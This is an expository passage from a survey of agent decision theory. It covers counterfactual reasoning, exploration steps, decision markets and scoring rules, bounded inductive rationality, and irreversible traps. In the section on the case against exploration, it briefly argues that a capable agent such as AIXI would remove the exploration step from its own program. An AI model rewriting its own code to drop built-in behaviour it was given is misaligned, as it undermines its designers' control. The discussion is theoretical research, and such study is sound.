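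| Embedder | Opponent of the inserted strategy |
|---|---|
| Copy | The same strategy |
| Spoofer | An ADT agent that thinks it is facing the inserted strategy |
| Delusion | An ADT agent that thinks it is facing another ADT agent |

If the agent inserts itself, all three give the true situation and so pass the reality filter. Spoofer has the highest predicted payoff, because an opponent that knows it is facing someone who never swerves will learn to swerve. Both agents pick Spoofer, each acting as if it could move first and the other would adapt, so both go straight and crash.

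*Where does ADT Go Wrong?* attributes ADT's error to the reality filter, which checks the embedder on the agent as a whole instead of on the strategy the agent finally selects. A commenter proposed requiring both checks. The stricter filter would exclude Spoofer, but it might also turn ADT into something like the basic decision rule, which fails Agent Simulates Predictor.

According to a later defence of ADT, the crash would not happen. The real opponent chooses among three embedders, whereas the opponent in Spoofer uses only one. If the agent always went straight, it would keep crashing while Spoofer kept predicting that the opponent would swerve. Spoofer would eventually fail the filter, and the other two embedders recommend swerving.

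One of ADT's inventors replied with a different version of Spoofer, in which the opponent responds to whichever program the agent inserts. When the agent inserts itself, Spoofer predicts a crash, which matches reality, so it passes. It also predicts a high utility for a program that never swerves, so the agent still goes straight. This requires an embedder to return different utilities for two programs that behave identically. ADT originally had a continuity condition that excludes such embedders, and the inventor accepted that the answer might depend on it. But the proof that ADT performs well relies on that condition too, so the proof doesn't cover chicken.

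#### Correct estimates and poor results

An agent that uses embedders can do badly even when all its estimates are correct. Suppose an agent must choose between a plain box and a shiny box, and it values the shiny box itself at $10. A predictor that knows the agent's program puts $1,000 in whichever box the agent won't take. The embedder replaces the agent with a given strategy but doesn't change the predictor's forecast of the real agent. Whichever box the agent takes, it can calculate that the other would have paid far more, and it ends up taking each about half the time. According to this embedder, always taking the shiny box would earn a little over $500 on average, and so would always taking the plain one. Both estimates are correct, but the agent averages about $5.

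This contradicts a claimed theorem that the agent does at least as well as every strategy on its list. The inventor replied that the original agent is defined as a limit that the predictor may be unable to compute, so the predictor may not know which box the agent will take. But the inventor agreed that the proof contains an error, and a simpler example shows it. Suppose an agent earns 1 for matching the move of an opponent who uses the same probabilities. "Always left" and "always right" both earn 1, but an even mixture of the two earns only 0.5 on average. ADT can settle on the mixture because it treats "always left" and "always right" as equally good.

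#### Checking an embedder by how often the agent uses it

In chicken, a problem remains even without Spoofer. Copy recommends swerving 90% of the time, at random, which earns

0.9 · 0.8 + 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.81

against an opponent who does the same. Delusion treats the opponent's behaviour as fixed and recommends going straight if the opponent swerves often enough. Suppose the agent uses Copy in 90% of rounds and Delusion in 10%. Its opponent swerves in 81% of rounds, so going straight promises 0.81 too, and the agent has no reason to change. But both drivers run the same program and read the same prices, so they use Delusion in the same rounds and crash in all of them. The agent averages 0.9 · 0.81, or about 0.73.

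*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) traces this to a gap between two estimates. Inserting "go straight" into Delusion gives an estimate of 0.81, but the agent's expected utility conditional on picking Delusion is 0. The conditional estimate is more accurate here, but the agent can't rely on such estimates in general, because an enforcing trader can keep one low for an embedder the agent never picks.

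The proposed solution is to multiply the gap by the probability that the agent picks the embedder and discard the embedder if the product exceeds the tolerance. For Delusion, the product is 0.1 · 0.81, or 0.081. As the tolerance falls to zero, the agent has to use Delusion less and less. If the agent almost never picks an embedder, the product is close to zero whatever the conditional estimate is, so the embedder passes and the agent judges it by the utility from inserting a strategy. An enforcing trader therefore can't exclude a good embedder by betting against it while the agent avoids it.

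With this filter, *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves that the agent's average shortfall per round, compared with always using the best strategy according to the true embedder, falls to zero. The proof requires a finite list that contains the true embedder, which must pass both filters, so inserting a strategy into it must agree with conditioning on the agent's choosing that strategy. The market's expectations must also match the actual utilities on average over time.

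The proof is difficult to extend to a list that grows over time. If the list gains an embedder every round, the tolerance has to shrink faster than 1/n to keep many small errors from adding up. But if it shrinks too fast, the agent would discard the true embedder as well. The rate at which the market learns that the true embedder is accurate might be too slow for any program to compute, in which case nobody could choose a safe tolerance in advance.

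### Scoring the estimate for the action taken

*An environment for studying counterfactuals* starts from the problem of exploration steps that a predictor can't foresee. In early exploration, an early stage of the market determines when the agent explores, so a predictor that has run the market for longer can foresee these steps. But by the time the agent acts, it too has run the market for longer. Suppose that on day one million, it explores only if a price from day 20 was below some threshold. It can look up that price, see that it isn't exploring today, and conclude that it won't take the action it likes less. That action then has probability zero again, although the agent takes it on other days.

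The test reproduces this situation without a logical inductor. The agent receives a prior and an observation and outputs a distribution over utilities for each action. The environment usually takes the action with the highest average utility under the agent's distribution, but in a small share of cases it takes an exploration action instead. The prior has to describe the agent's behaviour accurately, but that behaviour depends on the prior, so the test uses a fixed point, a prior that remains accurate when the agent responds to it. There may be several fixed points, and the agent has to do well at all of them.

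An agent does well if it earns high utility and its estimate for the action it took is close to the true distribution. The test measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

Suppose the robot observes whether the street is quiet and whether this is an exploration round. If it ignores both facts, it can't learn how traffic affects crossing, but if it uses both, crossing may again have probability zero. It could use only the traffic report. This works if crossing has the same result in both kinds of round, which may be false if a predictor can foresee which kind it will be. The test doesn't determine which information the agent should ignore.

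Accuracy on the chosen action is also a weak requirement. Suppose crossing always earns 10 and waiting earns 0. An agent could predict 10 for crossing in exploration rounds and −10 in all others, while always predicting 0 for waiting. It would wait in every normal round, and every prediction the test checks would be correct. Someone who knows the environment could see the mistake from the agent's low utility, but the agent couldn't detect it from its own accuracy score.

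### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers state the problem more precisely, and some propose new ways to fill in the missing estimates, but these still need assumptions. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) shows that even plenty of data about every action may not be enough to answer a counterfactual question. Its example is a boat pushed by an unseen current. A program can learn from experience where each heading leads on average, but not where a particular boat would have gone on another heading in the same current.

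Suppose the boat is equally likely to land at the north dock or the south dock, whichever of two headings it picks. The records would look the same whether the current alone determines where it lands or changing the heading always switches the dock. But if the boat has just landed at the north dock, the other heading would also have taken it there in the first case and to the south dock in the second. The paper's approximation assumes that changing the action changes the result by about the same amount in every current, so its error depends on how strongly the action's effect varies with the hidden current.

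*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers actions that the agent's policy gives probability zero. It specifies how other agents' policies might depend on the agent's own, rather than making the common assumption that they would behave as before if it deviated. An agent that considers deviating then infers that it must be in a different universe from the actual one, where the others may also act differently. This can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The agent gets a definite answer about an untried action, but the answer depends on which relations between the agents the model allows. As in Troll Bridge, the agent also infers from the action what kind of world it would take that action in.

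*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies versions of AIXI that predict their own actions by the same rules as their observations. According to the paper, nobody has proved the common assumption that the simplest such version fails. Unlike the original AIXI, such an agent divides by a small probability when it conditions on an unlikely action.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) runs into the same difficulty with its proposed Scientist AI, a system meant to answer questions rather than pursue goals. To avoid self-fulfilling forecasts, users could ask what would happen if the system's answer had no influence on the world. But if that scenario contradicts the training data, any probability could appear valid. The paper suggests asking a second copy of the system whether revealing the answer might do harm. This could keep people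 from seeing a dangerous answer, but it wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

### Whether exploration is a hack

A commenter on *An environment for studying counterfactuals* was "pretty sure exploration is a hack". On this view, an agent shouldn't have to act against its own judgement now and then to make good decisions. Until it finishes thinking, it doesn't know what it will do, because it might still find a good argument for any option, and this natural uncertainty should be enough without forced exploration.

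Another commenter asked why, in that case, nearly all bandit algorithms explore. The reply was that a bandit algorithm plays many rounds and can use what it learns in later ones. The reply called exploration a hack only when it is used in a one-off problem just to make the counterfactuals well defined. For example, the essay *mixed strategy ratifiability implies cdt edt* gives every action a probability of at least ε so that the conditional expectations exist, not so that anybody can learn from the rare actions.

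Another commenter agreed that exploration is a hack but was happy to rely on it for now, since keeping an agent from becoming too certain is a separate problem from defining counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* argues that counterfactuals need no separate definition. An agent's counterfactual expectations should equal its conditional ones, because otherwise someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. The essay still treats Troll Bridge as a real problem for agents that equate the two. The argument also does little to constrain expectations about an action the agent is certain not to take, since bets that depend on that action would be void.

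Natural uncertainty doesn't protect the agent from an enforcing trader, though. More thinking helps if the agent can calculate the result, as when it can run the correct embedder. Working through simpler versions of a problem may also help, because it gives the agent many attempts in thought before its first real one. But the agent has to know which simpler versions resemble the real problem.

If the agent can't calculate the result and can't assume such a resemblance, it has to learn through some failures. Suppose one of ten buttons gives a reward of 1 and the other nine give a shock. An agent that knows nothing else about them will get 4.5 shocks on average before it finds the right one. If it knows that the right button is the only green one, it will get none. But if it is certain of that rule and the rule is wrong, it will never press the right button.

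## Rewarding forecasts and advice about actions

An agent that has to learn by trial can take advice on what to try. Paying advisers for accuracy has the same problem that makes the enforcing trader possible: an adviser loses no money on a false claim about an action the agent doesn't take. Researchers have looked for payment rules that make advisers lose money on such claims, and for ways of choosing actions that such claims can't influence.

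### How a forecaster profits from a false claim

The economist Robin Hanson proposed using markets to make decisions. In a decision market, forecasters predict what will happen if the decision-maker picks each option. The decision-maker then picks the option with the best forecast, and bets on the other options are void. An agent that follows the basic decision rule with a logical inductor works much the same way.

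*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's current forecast is 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. One forecaster believes the right figures are 70% and 80%.

Suppose that forecasters earn $1,000 times the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the forecast, where the result counts as 1 if the developer finishes on time and 0 otherwise. In an ordinary prediction market, a forecaster expects to earn most under this rule by reporting what they believe. Rules with this property are called strictly proper. Raising A's forecast from 60% to 70% earns $70 if A finishes on time and costs $130 if A is late, so the forecaster expects

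0.7 · $70 − 0.3 · $130 = $10.

But the forecaster gets this payment only if the manager hires A. If the forecaster is honest, the manager hires B, whose forecast was already right, and the forecaster earns nothing. If the forecaster also lowers B's forecast to 65%, the manager hires A and the forecaster expects to earn $10. The bets on B are then void, so the forecaster loses no money by lying, but the manager gets a developer with a 70% chance of finishing on time instead of 80%. Unlike the enforcing trader, which only broke even on its false bets, this forecaster profits from lying.

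Othman and Sandholm first formalised the problem in 2010. They showed that if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule makes honest reporting optimal for every forecaster in a decision market.

### Paying more for unlikely options

In Chen and colleagues' remedy, the decision-maker takes every option with positive probability and divides each payment by the probability it gave the option it took. Inverse-propensity weighting corrects rewards in the same way.

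Suppose the manager commits to hiring the developer with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other 5% of the time. The table gives the forecaster's expected payments.

| Forecast for B | Expected payment for A's forecast | Expected payment for B's forecast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 0.05 · $10/0.05 = $10 | $0 | $10 |
| 65% (false) | 0.95 · $10/0.95 = $10 | 0.05 · (−$22.50)/0.05 = −$22.50 | −$12.50 |

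The forecaster now expects $10 for improving the forecast about A, regardless of whom the manager is likely to hire, and lying about B has an expected cost of $22.50. Individual payments can be large. If the forecaster is honest and the manager happens to hire A, the manager owes $70/0.05 = $1,400 if A finishes on time, and the forecaster owes $2,600 if A is late.

Chen and colleagues prove that the positive probabilities are necessary. Suppose the manager never hires B, and two forecasters disagree only about B. Any given report earns both the same on average, so no payment rule can make each strictly prefer their own honest report.

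The probability can be small, but the possible payments grow as it shrinks. A manager who can afford to pay at most $1,400 for the improvement to A's forecast has to hire A at least 5% of the time, and lowering that to 0.5% would take a budget of $14,000. If the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, the possible loss has no limit. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) also objects to the high variance of the payments and the inefficiency of picking options with worse forecasts.

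A manager may not keep the commitment, either. Few managers who learn that B is better would hire A because of a random draw, and Chen and colleagues concede that this is "simply not credible behavior". Their guarantee also covers only one forecast at a time, by forecasters who don't care about risk and have no other stake in the decision. Someone who trades repeatedly may mislead the others early and profit from their mistakes later. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as a hard problem in general.

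An exploring agent keeps its commitment automatically because exploration is part of its program. In the earlier left–right game, scaling the contracts this way would bankrupt the enforcing trader the first time the agent went left, instead of after about 10,000 rounds.

### Two forecasters with opposite interests

When a decision-maker won't randomise, no proper scoring rule can strictly reward accuracy about the actions they don't take, according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). But some rules do reward a single forecaster for leading the decision-maker to the best action and for forecasting its result accurately. A simpler rule, which scores the forecaster by the utility the decision-maker obtains, rewards good decisions but gives many false forecasts the same score as the truth.

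Rewarding utility requires the decision-maker to put a number on it. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) tries to avoid both this and randomising. He starts with Othman and Sandholm's example, in which one action gives a good result with probability 50% and another with probability 25%. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual result. An honest forecaster expects a score of −0.69, because the decision-maker takes the better action. A forecaster who gives the better action only a 20% chance of a good result gets the decision-maker to take the worse one, and expects −0.56 because its result is easier to predict.

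Hudson's solution is to ask at least two forecasters and give each their own score minus the average score of the others. For each action, the decision-maker believes the most favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best. Suppose one of two forecasters puts the better action at 20% while the other honestly says 50%. The decision-maker takes the better action, and the dishonest forecaster can expect to lose 0.22 to the honest one. If both say 20%, each gets zero, and either could expect to gain 0.22 by switching to 50%. A forecaster who claims 60% for the worse action gets the decision-maker to take it, but then expects to lose 0.25 to an honest rival.

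A forecaster no longer gains by steering the decision towards a predictable action, because doing so raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best action and all forecasters predict its outcome accurately. He also proves that among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this.

Believing the favourable forecast also matters, because one honest forecaster is then enough to get the better action taken. If the decision-maker believed the unfavourable forecast, a single pessimist could, like the enforcing trader, block that action and never be tested.

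The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for an agent like the robot. If both of its forecasters believe that crossing is fatal, they will say so, and the robot will stay on the pavement. The payments give forecasters a reason to reveal what they know, but they don't produce any new information about crossing.

Forecasts for untaken actions can also stay somewhat wrong, but not too wrong, because a rival could then exaggerate the value of such an action, get the decision-maker to take it, and still be more accurate. Under a rule Hudson describes, the decision-maker takes any action the forecasters disagree about, which makes them honest about every action. But if the forecasts contain slight errors, the decision-maker ends up taking an action more or less at random. A decision-maker who accepts some randomness can do better by randomising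 only over actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth. Forecasters then have to be honest about all of those actions, and the decision-maker never has to risk a disastrous one.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions. Networks trained only on their own accuracy became more accurate about the action taken and less accurate about actions overall, and the decision-maker's utility stopped rising. With zero-sum training, accuracy and utility both kept improving. The simulated decision-maker chose at random, favouring actions with better forecasts, so these experiments don't test the claim that randomising is unnecessary.

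### Advice with a promise attached

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, replaces forecasts about every action with advice about which action to take. In each round t, an agent picks one of finitely many options, outputs an estimate e_t of the reward it will get, and then gets a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define rewards for the options the agent didn't pick.

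A hypothesis is a program that, in each round, outputs a recommended option and a number h_t between 0 and 1. The number, called the hypothesis's promise, is the reward the agent is supposed to get by following the recommendation. For the agent that outputs 5 or 10, one hypothesis is "output 10 and get 1". The theory applies to any chosen set of hypotheses, such as all those computable within some time limit.

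A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two requirements. It must not overestimate, which means that the average

(1/T) · Σ (e_t − r_t), over rounds t = 1 to T,

eventually stays below any given positive number. An agent could satisfy this by always estimating zero, so the theory also requires it to cover every hypothesis in the set.

A hypothesis outpromises the agent in round t if h_t > e_t. For each hypothesis, the agent has a test set M of rounds in which it picked the recommended option. The hypothesis's record up to round T is

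Σ (r_t − h_t), over the rounds t in M up to T.

The agent covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis outpromises the agent only finitely often, or if the hypothesis's record falls towards minus infinity over the rounds in which it outpromises the agent. Each test can lower the record by at most 1, so the agent must run infinitely many tests of any hypothesis that keeps outpromising it. The agent may keep rejecting such a hypothesis only if the test results fall far enough short of what the hypothesis promised.

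#### The 5-and-10 problem again

Suppose an agent outputs 5 every time and earns 0.5. Its estimates may average at most 0.5 in the long run, so the hypothesis "output 10 and get 1" outpromises it infinitely often. The agent then has to test this hypothesis, and it earns exactly the promised 1 in every test. The hypothesis's record stays at zero, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and from some round on the agent's estimate must be 1. Since the agent must not overestimate, its average reward must approach 1, so the share of rounds in which it outputs anything other than 10 must approach zero.

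The same argument applies to any option that an efficient program can identify and that gives a reward of at least some computable amount whenever the agent takes it. In the long run, the agent receives at least that much reward on average.

This agent makes one estimate per round, for the option it takes, instead of a conditional expectation for every action. It can always compare that estimate with the reward, and an enforcing trader would have no estimate of an untaken action to keep low. The agent tests advice, which consists of an option and a promised reward, by following it. A hypothesis that recommends 10 and promises nothing never outpromises the agent, so it has no influence.

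The guarantee also covers rewards that only look random. Suppose that in round t one option pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π, and another pays a known amount x_t. If the agent can't predict these digits any better than a coin toss, the hypothesis "take the digit and get 0.49" earns about 0.5 per test. This is more than the predicted 0.49, so the hypothesis's record rises and the agent can't keep rejecting it. The same holds for predictions of 0.499 and so on. The agent therefore learns to take the digit when x_t is below 0.5 and the known amount when x_t is above 0.5.

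#### An auction that satisfies the theory

Oesterheld and colleagues show that such agents exist for any sequence of decision problems, provided a program can list the hypotheses. Their construction holds an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids its promise or its wealth, whichever is smaller. The agent takes the option recommended by the highest bidder and uses the winning bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.

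Each hypothesis also gets an allowance. For example, the ith hypothesis on the list can get 1/(i²t) in round t. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over all rounds, but the total given to all hypotheses in a single round approaches zero as the rounds go on. The table shows what happens in the 5-and-10 problem with two hypotheses that start with nothing.

| Round | Bid of "output 5 and get 0.5" | Bid of "output 10 and get 1" | Output |
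|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 (tie) |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 10 |
| 6 and later | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

In round 5, the second hypothesis pays 0.52 and receives 1, so it can then afford to bid its full promise. The first hypothesis couldn't have prevented this with more money, because it never bids more than 0.5. A false hypothesis, "output 5 and get 1", could win for a while if it started with 1,000. But it would lose 0.5 in each round it won, and after about 2,000 such rounds it would have almost nothing left.

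The auction meets both requirements. No hypothesis can bid more than its wealth, so wealth never becomes negative, and the agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance. The average overestimate therefore has no positive limit. A hypothesis that keeps outpromising the agent must win infinitely often, because otherwise its allowance would eventually let it bid its full promise and win. Whenever it still outpromises the agent, its wealth must be below its promise, so it must have lost nearly all its allowance in tests. Since the allowance grows without limit, so do the losses on its record.

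#### Why the hypotheses need promises

A simpler agent could try different policies and follow whichever earned the most on average. Oesterheld and colleagues show how this can go wrong. In their example, an agent picks from a list of numbers each round and earns the number it picks. One policy always picks the largest number. The other picks the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tries the first policy mostly in rounds where every number is below 0.5, that policy will have the worse average, even though it never earns less than the second would in the same round.

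When policies make promises, the first policy can promise exactly the largest number on offer each time. Its record then stays at zero even if the agent tests it in poor rounds. Choosing the test rounds at random would also remove the bias, but Oesterheld and colleagues don't want their standard of rationality to require randomness that is independent of the environment.

### Predictors and other agents

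In a problem called the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one option pays 0.5. The other pays 1 if the agent's program picks the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical truth and picked the better option would contradict itself, because whichever option it picked, the other would be worth more. A boundedly rational inductive agent finds that the second option pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so it learns to take the 0.5 without needing to know that the second option would then have paid 1.

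In Newcomb's Problem, the agent learns to take one box if doing so earns the million every time. For this to happen, the predictor must foresee what the agent does in tests as well as what it usually does. A sufficiently powerful predictor could do this by running the auction itself, since the auction is deterministic.

If the predictor can't foresee the tests, the agent can only settle on ratifiable policies, like the value-based learners. In Garrabrant's game with a payoff that depends on the forecast, suppose the agent usually outputs 5 and averages about 104 (before scaling the rewards to between 0 and 1). The hypothesis "output 10 and get 108" keeps promising more than the agent expects, and each surprise test of it earns 109, so the agent has no grounds for rejecting it and can't settle on 5. The agent can settle on 10 and earn about 11, because surprise tests of 5 then earn only 6.

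When two such agents play a game against each other, many outcomes are possible. Each player has a guaranteed payoff, which is the most it can be sure of getting from a single fixed action. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a "folk theorem" for these games. If a probability distribution over pairs of actions gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs on average, then there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that distribution. Conversely, any such agent whose hypotheses include the simplest ones earns at least its guaranteed payoff in the long run.

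In the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, where mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each 1, the guaranteed amount is 1. Two such agents can therefore cooperate almost all the time, although each cares only about the current round. They can also defect almost all the time, and the theorem doesn't determine which is more likely.

The proof makes the agents cooperate through the timing of their tests. In most rounds, both cooperate and neither treats the round as a test. Occasionally, one player tests a hypothesis while the other defects. "Defect and get 4" then earns only 1, so its record becomes very poor. But "cooperate and get 2.9" earns 0 in its tests, although cooperating earns 3 in nearly all the remaining rounds. If the agent's estimate is only 2, it will keep rejecting this accurate advice. The definition allows this because a test set may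 leave out rounds in which the agent did what the hypothesis recommended. This can't happen in the 5-and-10 problem, where outputting 10 earns 1 in every round.

### What the guarantees cost

An agent that covers every hypothesis computable within some time limit needs more time than that limit. Otherwise, one of the hypotheses could compute the agent's next action, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. That promise would exceed the agent's estimate whenever the estimate was below 1, but the agent could never test it because it would never follow the recommendation. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses, by a factor that can grow arbitrarily slowly.

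The number of rounds is a bigger problem. If "output 10 and get 1" were tenth on the list instead of second, its allowances would take about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to add up to more than 0.5. An allowance of 1/(i²√t) would shorten this to about 660 rounds. But the total allowance limits how much the agent can overestimate, and this change would raise that limit for the first million rounds from about 24 to about 3,300.

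The agent's lack of estimates for untaken actions is also a limitation, because it can't estimate how much it would lose by outputting 5, whereas a logical inductor with good conditional estimates could. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether one can strengthen the theory to give agents beliefs as coherent as a logical inductor's. They conjecture that one could build a boundedly rational inductive agent from a logical inductor that explores randomly or pseudo-randomly.

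The agent must also keep testing any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the agent expects, however badly earlier tests went. The auction makes failed tests rarer, since a hypothesis that has lost its wealth needs more allowance before it can win again. But the theory counts only the reward in the current round, so the counted loss from a failed test is never more than 1, whatever the test's effect on later rounds.

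## When exploring can do permanent harm

An agent can lose more than one round's reward in a failed trial if the trial changes what it can do afterwards. A robot that steps in front of a lorry also loses all the reward it would have gained later. A trap is an outcome that permanently removes the agent's access to good results.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two states. In the starting state, action a earns 1 and leaves the agent where it is. Action b takes it to a trap, a state where it earns 0 forever whatever it does. In a second world, a and b have swapped roles. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in has to guess. If it picks a first with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second, and one of these probabilities is at least one half. Over T rounds, the agent therefore loses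 about T/2 or more on average in at least one of the worlds.

This loss compared with the best policy is the agent's regret. Learning theorists usually aim for sublinear regret, which grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so that the average loss per round falls to zero. No algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in both of Kosoy's worlds. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar example the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

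### Why trying everything fails

If exploration leads an agent to take a fatal action with probability 0.001 in each round, the agent survives 1,000 rounds with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and 10,000 rounds with probability of about 1 in 22,000. The table shows what happens if the probability of a fatal action falls over time instead.

| Probability of the fatal action in round n | Survives 1,000 rounds | Survives a million rounds | Survives forever |
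|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 37% | almost never | 0 |
| 0.001/n | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.001/2^n | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |

The agent can survive forever only if the expected number of times it tries a fatal action, over all rounds, is finite. But if that number is finite, a sufficiently rich enforcing trader may never go bankrupt. No rate of random exploration for a given action is both low enough to allow survival and high enough to ensure the trader goes bankrupt, and the agent doesn't know beforehand which untried actions are fatal. Density-zero exploration keeps the expected number infinite, so it is eventually fatal too.

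If the agent explores with probability 0.001/n in round n, it still has an even chance of being alive after about 10³⁰¹ rounds. However, it learns very little, since the expected number of trials of the action in the first million rounds is only 0.014.

Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) notes that learning without resets requires such an assumption, for example that the agent can get from any state to any other. The paper cites a lower bound on regret of order √(DSAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, T the number of rounds, and D the diameter, which is the time it takes to travel between the two states that are hardest to connect. A trap makes the diameter infinite because no route leads out of it.

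Other guarantees assume the agent is reset at regular intervals, or compare it only with the best it could still do from its current state. Plaut and colleagues point out that an agent in Hell fully meets the second standard, because no other action would earn more. Kosoy adds that algorithms with guarantees of this kind for sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

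### The case against exploration steps

*Musings on Exploration* defends exploration steps against the Troll Bridge problem but rejects them because of traps. Its argument has four premises:

1. The real world contains traps. The essay's examples include launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward near the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits.
2. An agent that keeps exploring forever will eventually enter such a trap.
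3. A capable agent would foresee this and remove the exploration step from its own program.
4. The usual decision problems for logical inductors give each round a separate utility, so they cannot represent the loss of all later rounds.

If the first two premises are true, exploration steps lead to disaster in the real world. The third implies that these steps wouldn't last in a capable agent, and the fourth explains why the theory doesn't reveal the danger. In Garrabrant's left–right game, an agent that loses a round simply plays the next one. A trap could be added by letting one day's output reduce the payoffs on all later days, but the basic decision rule compares only the current day's utilities, so it would not account for the later losses.

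The essay supports the third premise with the example of AIXI. AIXI follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to its own beliefs, so by those beliefs, forced exploration can't improve the policy. This gives AIXI a reason to remove the exploration step whether or not its beliefs are accurate. A robot that wrongly believed crossing was fatal would have the same reason to remove the step that could correct its mistake.

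A commenter doubted that an agent would remove exploration it recognised as useful. The commenter compared keeping exploration to keeping the chicken rule, and compared both to taking one box in a version of Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes, where what the agent sees depends on how it would respond to what it might have seen. The comparison is imperfect because exploring, unlike the chicken rule, makes the agent actually take the dangerous action.

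#### Letting simpler copies explore

Another commenter suggested an agent need not do most of the exploring itself. An agent with a brain of size 10¹⁰⁰⁰ could simulate one of size 10⁹⁹⁹ facing the 5-and-10 problem and learn how its output relates to its utility. Each agent would still have some chance of exploring with irreversible results, but only a few would do so.

The essay's author replied that the standard exploration step would still make each agent explore infinitely often. Simpler copies might help an agent learn faster, but the agent would take just as many exploration steps unless someone changed the rule so that it explored less after learning from the copies.

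### When a trap depends on the description

A commenter on *Musings on Exploration* also argued that whether an environment contains a trap depends on how we divide our uncertainty into hypotheses. Suppose action A leads to heaven with probability 70% and otherwise to hell, while action B leads to each with probability 50%. If these probabilities describe a single random environment, A is the better choice, and an agent that takes it makes no mistake even if it ends up in hell.

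We can describe the same situation as uncertainty about which of several deterministic worlds is real. If the results of A and B are independent, there are four possible worlds.

| Result of A | Result of B | Probability | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heaven | Heaven | 35% | either |
| Heaven | Hell | 35% | A |
| Hell | Heaven | 15% | B |
| Hell | Hell | 15% | either |

The agent should still take A, which still leads to heaven 70% of the time. But an agent that knew which world it was in could reach heaven 85% of the time, because it would avoid the trap that the uninformed agent falls into in the third row. The uninformed agent's expected regret is now 15 percentage points instead of zero, although neither its choice nor its chance of reaching heaven has changed.

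As a more realistic case, the commenter imagined a deeper theory that predicts quantum events we consider random. A strategy that is optimal for an agent that knows only quantum theory might look suicidal to an agent that knows the deeper theory.

The essay claimed that most traps leave clues elsewhere. For example, a small nuclear test shows how dangerous a full arsenal is. The commenter objected that getting a clue may be as dangerous as the trap itself. Suppose humanity could escape the heat death of the universe only by triggering a controlled vacuum collapse, and the experiments needed to learn how might trigger an uncontrolled one. No design could be almost certain to handle every case like this. The commenter thought a more meaningful aim was an agent that is optimal relative to its designers' beliefs.

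### Curiosity and the asymptotically optimal agent

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even a weak guarantee can require fatal exploration. Let V^π(h_t) be the discounted average reward, between 0 and 1, that an agent with policy π can expect after the history h_t. Let V*(h_t) be the most that any policy could expect from the same point. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

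V*(h_t) − V^π(h_t) → 0

with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over time falls to zero. Both standards judge the agent from wherever its history has left it, so they don't penalise it for falling into a trap.

The theorem also assumes that the real environment contains no heaven, meaning that no sequence of actions has a value approaching 1. The agent may receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time. Under this assumption, for any event E, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will either cause E or lose access to it, with probability 1.

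An event is accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable kind of situation from which a fixed computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps with at least some fixed probability ε. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent therefore ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. For the weak version, the dangerous situations must also make up a positive share of all rounds.

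#### Why the agent has to try everything

Suppose the robot often stands at a busy road and has stepped into it blindfolded exactly five times. Imagine a world identical to the real one, except that a sixth blindfolded step leads to the maximum reward forever. If the robot never takes that step, it can never distinguish the two worlds. In the imagined world, it could get a value of 1 by stepping into the road, but it keeps getting less because it acts as it does in the real world, which contains no heaven. The imagined world is computable, so the robot's policy is not asymptotically optimal in every computable world.

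The robot must therefore take the sixth step and, by the same argument, the seventh, the eighth and so on. If each of these steps is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving k of them is at most (1 − ε)^k, which falls to zero as k grows. The proof for longer sequences of actions is similar.

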